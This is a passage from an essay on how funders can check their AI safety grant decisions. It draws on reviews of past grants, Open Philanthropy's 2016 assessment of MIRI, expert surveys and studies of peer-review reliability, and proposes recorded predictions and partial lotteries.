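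An organisation that refuses donations has to rely more on its other funders. If a tester received $4 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic staff and another $4 million from Coefficient, refusing the staff donations would leave it with $6 million, two thirds of it from Coefficient.

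## Checking evaluations against what happened

Suppose the foundation gave its $1 million to the interpretability group three years ago and now wants to know whether its grantmaker chose well. It could ask other experts whether they would have made the same choice, or compare the grantmaker's predictions with what happened. It could also look at how the group has done since, for example whether it has published good papers and found new donors.

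Good results on all of these checks would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the risk of catastrophe had fallen. The experts may all be making the same mistake, the predictions may be about papers that change nothing, and the group may have grown mainly because its director is good at raising money. The checks are still worth making, because someone who often misjudges whether a group will finish its project is unlikely to be good at judging how much the project will help the world.

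### Reviews of past grants

Few people have checked what became of AI safety grants. Nuño Sempere (2021) did so in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covers two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund, from November 2018 and April 2019. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done this. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and rated 23 grants, leaving out another five because of possible conflicts of interest.

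| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The share would be 74% if all six grants with little information had also done well. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, closer to the 41% of the money that went to successful grants. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately takes risks.

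He had been inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up some of these grants, he learned that several people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. A quick search therefore favours grantees who write a lot online.

The ratings also depend on what the fund expected, which Sempere had to infer from its public explanations, some of which he found opaque. A fund with low expectations would get better ratings. One of his two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about alignment. Miles's videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, although he didn't know whether any viewers had become researchers or donors. The other is a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, whose organiser said it had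 survived and become financially independent.

People who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than those who hadn't. Grantmakers can use this, but a fund that relied on it too heavily would favour people who can afford to work unpaid first. Sempere kept most of his individual verdicts private because a mistaken one could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's managers read them and found them at least somewhat useful.

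Manifund has reviewed some grants by its regrantors, experts who each receive a budget and choose grants independently. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson picked three that he liked and three that he thought fitted the programme badly. One that he liked was $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. Another was $9,000 for an overview of AI safety research. The overview attracted less attention than the previous year's, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared, but Richardson would still have supported the grant if he had known this.

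The three poor fits totalled $550,000, almost three times as much as Richardson's three favourites. Epoch AI received $200,000 for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might help companies improve their models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his regranting budget to a publishing project at his own organisation. SaferAI, which works on risk management, received $100,000, although Richardson worried that it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Manifund noticed that each was a large grant from one busy regrantor to an organisation that already had plenty of money.

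Manifund deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, but they came so early that they mostly reassess how the regrantors decided, not what happened afterwards. Hendrycks objected that his project had been online for only two weeks. SaferAI's regrantor still supported the grant, because few policy groups in the European Union had achieved anything and this one couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

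A later list from Manifund (2026), part of an appeal for donations, contains only successes. In one example, a regrantor paid $7,200 so that the philosopher Rob Long could spend five weeks studying AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. To help choose the list, Manifund had an AI tool rank its past regrants with hindsight, then included the top five and number eight.

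A list of successes doesn't show whether the funders who chose them were skilful or lucky. If ten equally skilled funders each make twenty grants, and every grant has a 1% chance of being a hit, there is an 87% chance that at least one funder will have a hit. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of its regranting programme, since hits-based giving relies on them. It also publishes its full record of regrants, so an outsider could count the failures too.

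### Timaeus and the $160 million grant

Manifund's best example is Timaeus. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training. The main backer, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, so he knew more about Hoogland than an application could show. The team announced its organisation, Timaeus, that October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 soon afterwards, and Coefficient Giving gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient.

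Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the regrant would have earned as an investment in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the first $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund has budgeted for regranting since the programme began.

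The 20% is a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The calculation also counts the full $160 million grant, but according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. If only the other $108 million counts, the regrant's value falls to about $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting budget.

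A more basic problem is that Manifund's formula counts a grant as a return, when it is a cost to the donor. An investor who sells shares in a successful start-up has more money than before, whereas Resolution's donor has $160 million less and is still waiting for results. If Resolution could do the same work for $16 million, donors would be better off, but the formula would show a tenth of the return.

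The grant shows that Coefficient thinks highly of the team, but Coefficient made the decision within six weeks of the first conversation, before the new organisation had done any research. If it misjudged the team, the regrantors may have made the same mistake three years earlier, and the formula would count the two mistakes as a great success. The regrant also probably caused some of the later support that now seems to confirm it was a good decision, since Hoogland is fairly sure that having well-known public backers helped Timaeus win money from other funders.

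Timaeus's research record is better evidence than the $160 million. Timaeus and its collaborators have published many papers, and Richardson thinks they have confirmed their main idea, that models go through distinct phases in training. But he calls his own understanding of the subject shallow, so a funder should ask a specialist.

Richardson thinks that Timaeus would probably have found other money, but that the regrant let it start several months sooner. If everything Timaeus did later also happened three months sooner, the regrant added three months of work by a team that is now large and well funded. But Resolution also needed Geoffrey Irving to lead it and Coefficient to start making very large grants, and both might have happened when they did without the regrant. In that case the regrant paid for some early research and a little security, which could still be good value for $143,000.

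One reader of Manifund's post proposed that large funders should repay the small funders that backed a project first, much as Lightcone Commons repays its direct grantors. This would reward small funders for speed, but also for guessing what Coefficient likes. A small funder that backed a good project Coefficient had wrongly rejected would get nothing back.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research

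A funder can also ask experts to judge the work itself. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was developing a basic theory of how AI systems should reason and make decisions. MIRI submitted five results it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the grant would pay for more hiring and Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra researcher would add.

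Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers read each of the four papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. A staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans, and the decision-makers and advisers then discussed everything for a day.

Most reviewers thought the papers were technically sound but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the papers as a whole to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

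Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It thought its assessment could easily be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic. It also valued MIRI's unusual approach and its early writing about alignment, and wanted to compensate staff for the time they had spent on the review. It admitted that it could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

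MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable, but thought the reviewers had underrated two papers that led directly to a better result called logical induction. No outside reviewer had seen that result, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Soares (2016) explained the connection in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One paper showed how to give probabilities to unproven mathematical claims while respecting logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 100%. The other showed how to learn from patterns, for example that a distant digit of pi is as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The simplest methods for these two tasks didn't work together, and attempts to combine them produced logical induction.

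Soares agreed that neither paper was very interesting alone. A reviewer could have judged each one correctly and still missed why MIRI cared about them. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned before the review that the most useful safety ideas would look simple, and that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If he was right, the difficulty of the mathematics is a poor guide to its value. But many worthless ideas look simple too, so simplicity doesn't help a funder find the good ones.

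Open Philanthropy had also asked Soares to predict the reviews. For the paper on logic, he gave a 20% chance that the outside reviews would be good, 60% that they would be "meh" and 20% that they would be bad. He gave a paper on computer-checked proofs only a 10% chance of a good review, but it was the paper that most impressed its outside reviewer. The other predictions are hard to score because nobody had defined the categories. "Unimpressive" sounds like "meh", but MIRI described the reviews of two papers as generally negative, which could count as bad.

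MIRI expected the reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group is making good progress, and reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't. A poor review then lowers the funder's estimate only to 47%. If reviewers were better at recognising progress and were unimpressed by good work only 30% of the time, the same review would lower the estimate to 25%. The funder therefore needs to know how well its reviewers recognise progress, which is hardest to find out in a field with few experts.

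A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine learning researcher, although Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. Giving one enthusiast so much weight is risky, because if 10% of qualified people would be excited by a weak result, a funder who asks ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one. But Open Philanthropy argued that MIRI's research had a small chance of being extremely valuable, and one well-qualified supporter is better evidence for that than for the claim that the research is probably good.

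Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so the advisers' main reservation looks stronger now than it did in 2016.

### Whether experts agree

If experts usually agreed about which research was worth funding, a funder could at least be confident that its choice didn't depend on whom it asked. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research. Only 53 took part, and each rated areas they knew.

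The respondents rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied each area's two average ratings to rank the 76 areas with at least three ratings for each statement. The table shows some of these areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

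| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 50 |
| Embedded agency, a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 59 |
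| Analysing the features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |

The university group could cite 13th place or 60th, depending on how it described its project. Respondents also disagreed strongly about the importance of the work on features and circuits. The variance of their ratings was 2.95, compared with 0.50 for monitoring agents. If half the respondents had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, the variance would have been about 4.

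The ranking is fragile because it relies on so few people. If one of the three who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. Different people rated different areas, so an area could also rank highly because its specialists rated generously or wanted more money for their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous. They ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

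The definitions also affect the rankings, since an area can score well by preventing accidents that kill a few hundred people, even if it does nothing about extinction. Controlling access to models ranked 44th largely because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much, a doubt that matters less for a funder with $1 billion. The survey also can't test Critch's high scores for accountability and fairness, since too few people rated any of the areas under those headings.

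Studies of medical research grants give a better idea of how much evaluators disagree, because several people can score the same application. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues simulated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) because real review records weren't available. The 43 reviewers assessed a shared set of 25 applications and showed no agreement about their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

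*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how much a given number of weaknesses lowered the score. This supports Green-Lowe's case for written scoring, since a funder can at least tell evaluators how much each kind of weakness should count.

Discussion made the panels look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Reviewers had persuaded colleagues on their own panel, but another panel would have reached a different view. So if an AI safety funder's staff agree after a long meeting, that isn't a sign that they are right.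 The funder would learn more by comparing the scores they wrote down before the meeting.

Evaluators seem better at recognising bad applications than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved money, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the best ones. Greater expertise made no difference. Part of the gap may exist because the range of fundable scores was narrow, so a small difference of opinion could move an application out of it.

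Agreement is sometimes higher. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers of these European Union research grants agreed closely even before they discussed the proposals. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found agreement between these extremes. It analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliability of 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the funder. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, and researchers often call 0.75 good.

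Averaging more reviews helps. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of n reviewers has a reliability of

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.26. At that level, the average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.51, and the average of twelve would have 0.81. Lower reliability is a drawback of having only three evaluators read each application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though nobody has published the reliability of its evaluators. That fund also doesn't average scores, so if its evaluators tended to disagree, an applicant's chances would depend heavily on who was evaluating that year.

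Hesselberg and colleagues traced only about 3% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' lasting habits, so replacing the harshest reviewers would achieve little. Specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Clearer criteria might help, but the team expects only small improvements and points out that some disagreement is healthy.

Even if reviewers agreed closely, they could still be wrong. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that applications with better scores did not reliably lead to more productive research. Medical funders can at least make that comparison, because they have thousands of finished grants and widely accepted measures of output.

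### Getting better evidence

The easiest improvement is to write predictions down before making a grant. The foundation's grantmaker could record a 60% chance that a legislator will introduce the policy group's draft within 18 months, and a 30% chance that an AI company will use the interpretability method before a release within three years. Each prediction needs a date and a result that a stranger could check, which Soares's "good", "meh" and "bad" lacked. The grantmaker should also make predictions about rejected applicants, because otherwise nobody will notice the good projects the foundation turned down.

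A few predictions can't show much about a grantmaker's accuracy. If events that a grantmaker considers 70% likely happen half the time, ten such predictions will on average produce five successes instead of seven, which could easily be bad luck. With 100 predictions, the gap between 50 and 70 would be hard to attribute to luck. Grantmakers could also improve their scores by predicting only easy things, so it helps to have a colleague predict the same events for comparison. Someone who makes good predictions about bills and papers may still misjudge whether they matter.

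A funder can set conditions for renewal in the same way. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that to renew its support for MIRI after two years, it would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case for MIRI's research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. MIRI knew roughly what it had to achieve, and outsiders could later ask whether it had.

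Predictions don't show what would have happened without a grant. To estimate that, funders could compare applicants who narrowly missed getting money with those who narrowly got it, and training programmes could do the same with the people they reject and accept. The Long-Term Future Fund could do this fairly easily, because its average ratings show who came close to the threshold. But a single round has too few applicants for a reliable comparison. With 12 in each group, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 40 percentage points. The method also suits small grants to individuals better than grants to organisations, which differ too much to compare well.

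In a partial lottery, evaluators reject the weak applications and draw lots among the rest. Comparing the winners with the losers is then fairer, because chance makes the two groups similar on average. UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors recommended this method for medical grants. It fits the evidence that reviewers recognise poor work more reliably than they rank good work, and it would save evaluators the time they now spend on close decisions.

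Lotteries do much less good than selection by evaluators if a few projects do most of the good and evaluators can recognise them. Suppose a fund can support 20 of 40 plausible projects, one of which would do 100 units of good and the others 1 unit each. A lottery would yield about 70 units on average, while evaluators with an 80% chance of picking the 100-unit project would yield about 99. A lottery could also fund a harmful project that the first screening had missed, though evaluators make that mistake too.

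Nobody knows whether AI safety evaluators can recognise exceptional projects. A funder could test this by having them score every plausible application, keeping the scores sealed and choosing grantees by lottery. If the winners with high scores later did no better than those with low scores, the scoring would not be worth the time it took. To avoid rejecting its clear favourites by chance, the funder could fund them as usual and use the lottery only for the rest, but it would learn less about how well its evaluators recognise the best projects.

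The Alignment Project could have chosen 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals by random draw. That would have left 41 similar teams for comparison, enough to measure a difference in success rates to within about 20 percentage points. It would have been kinder to hold the draw before the institute's researchers spent weeks helping all 101 teams improve their proposals.
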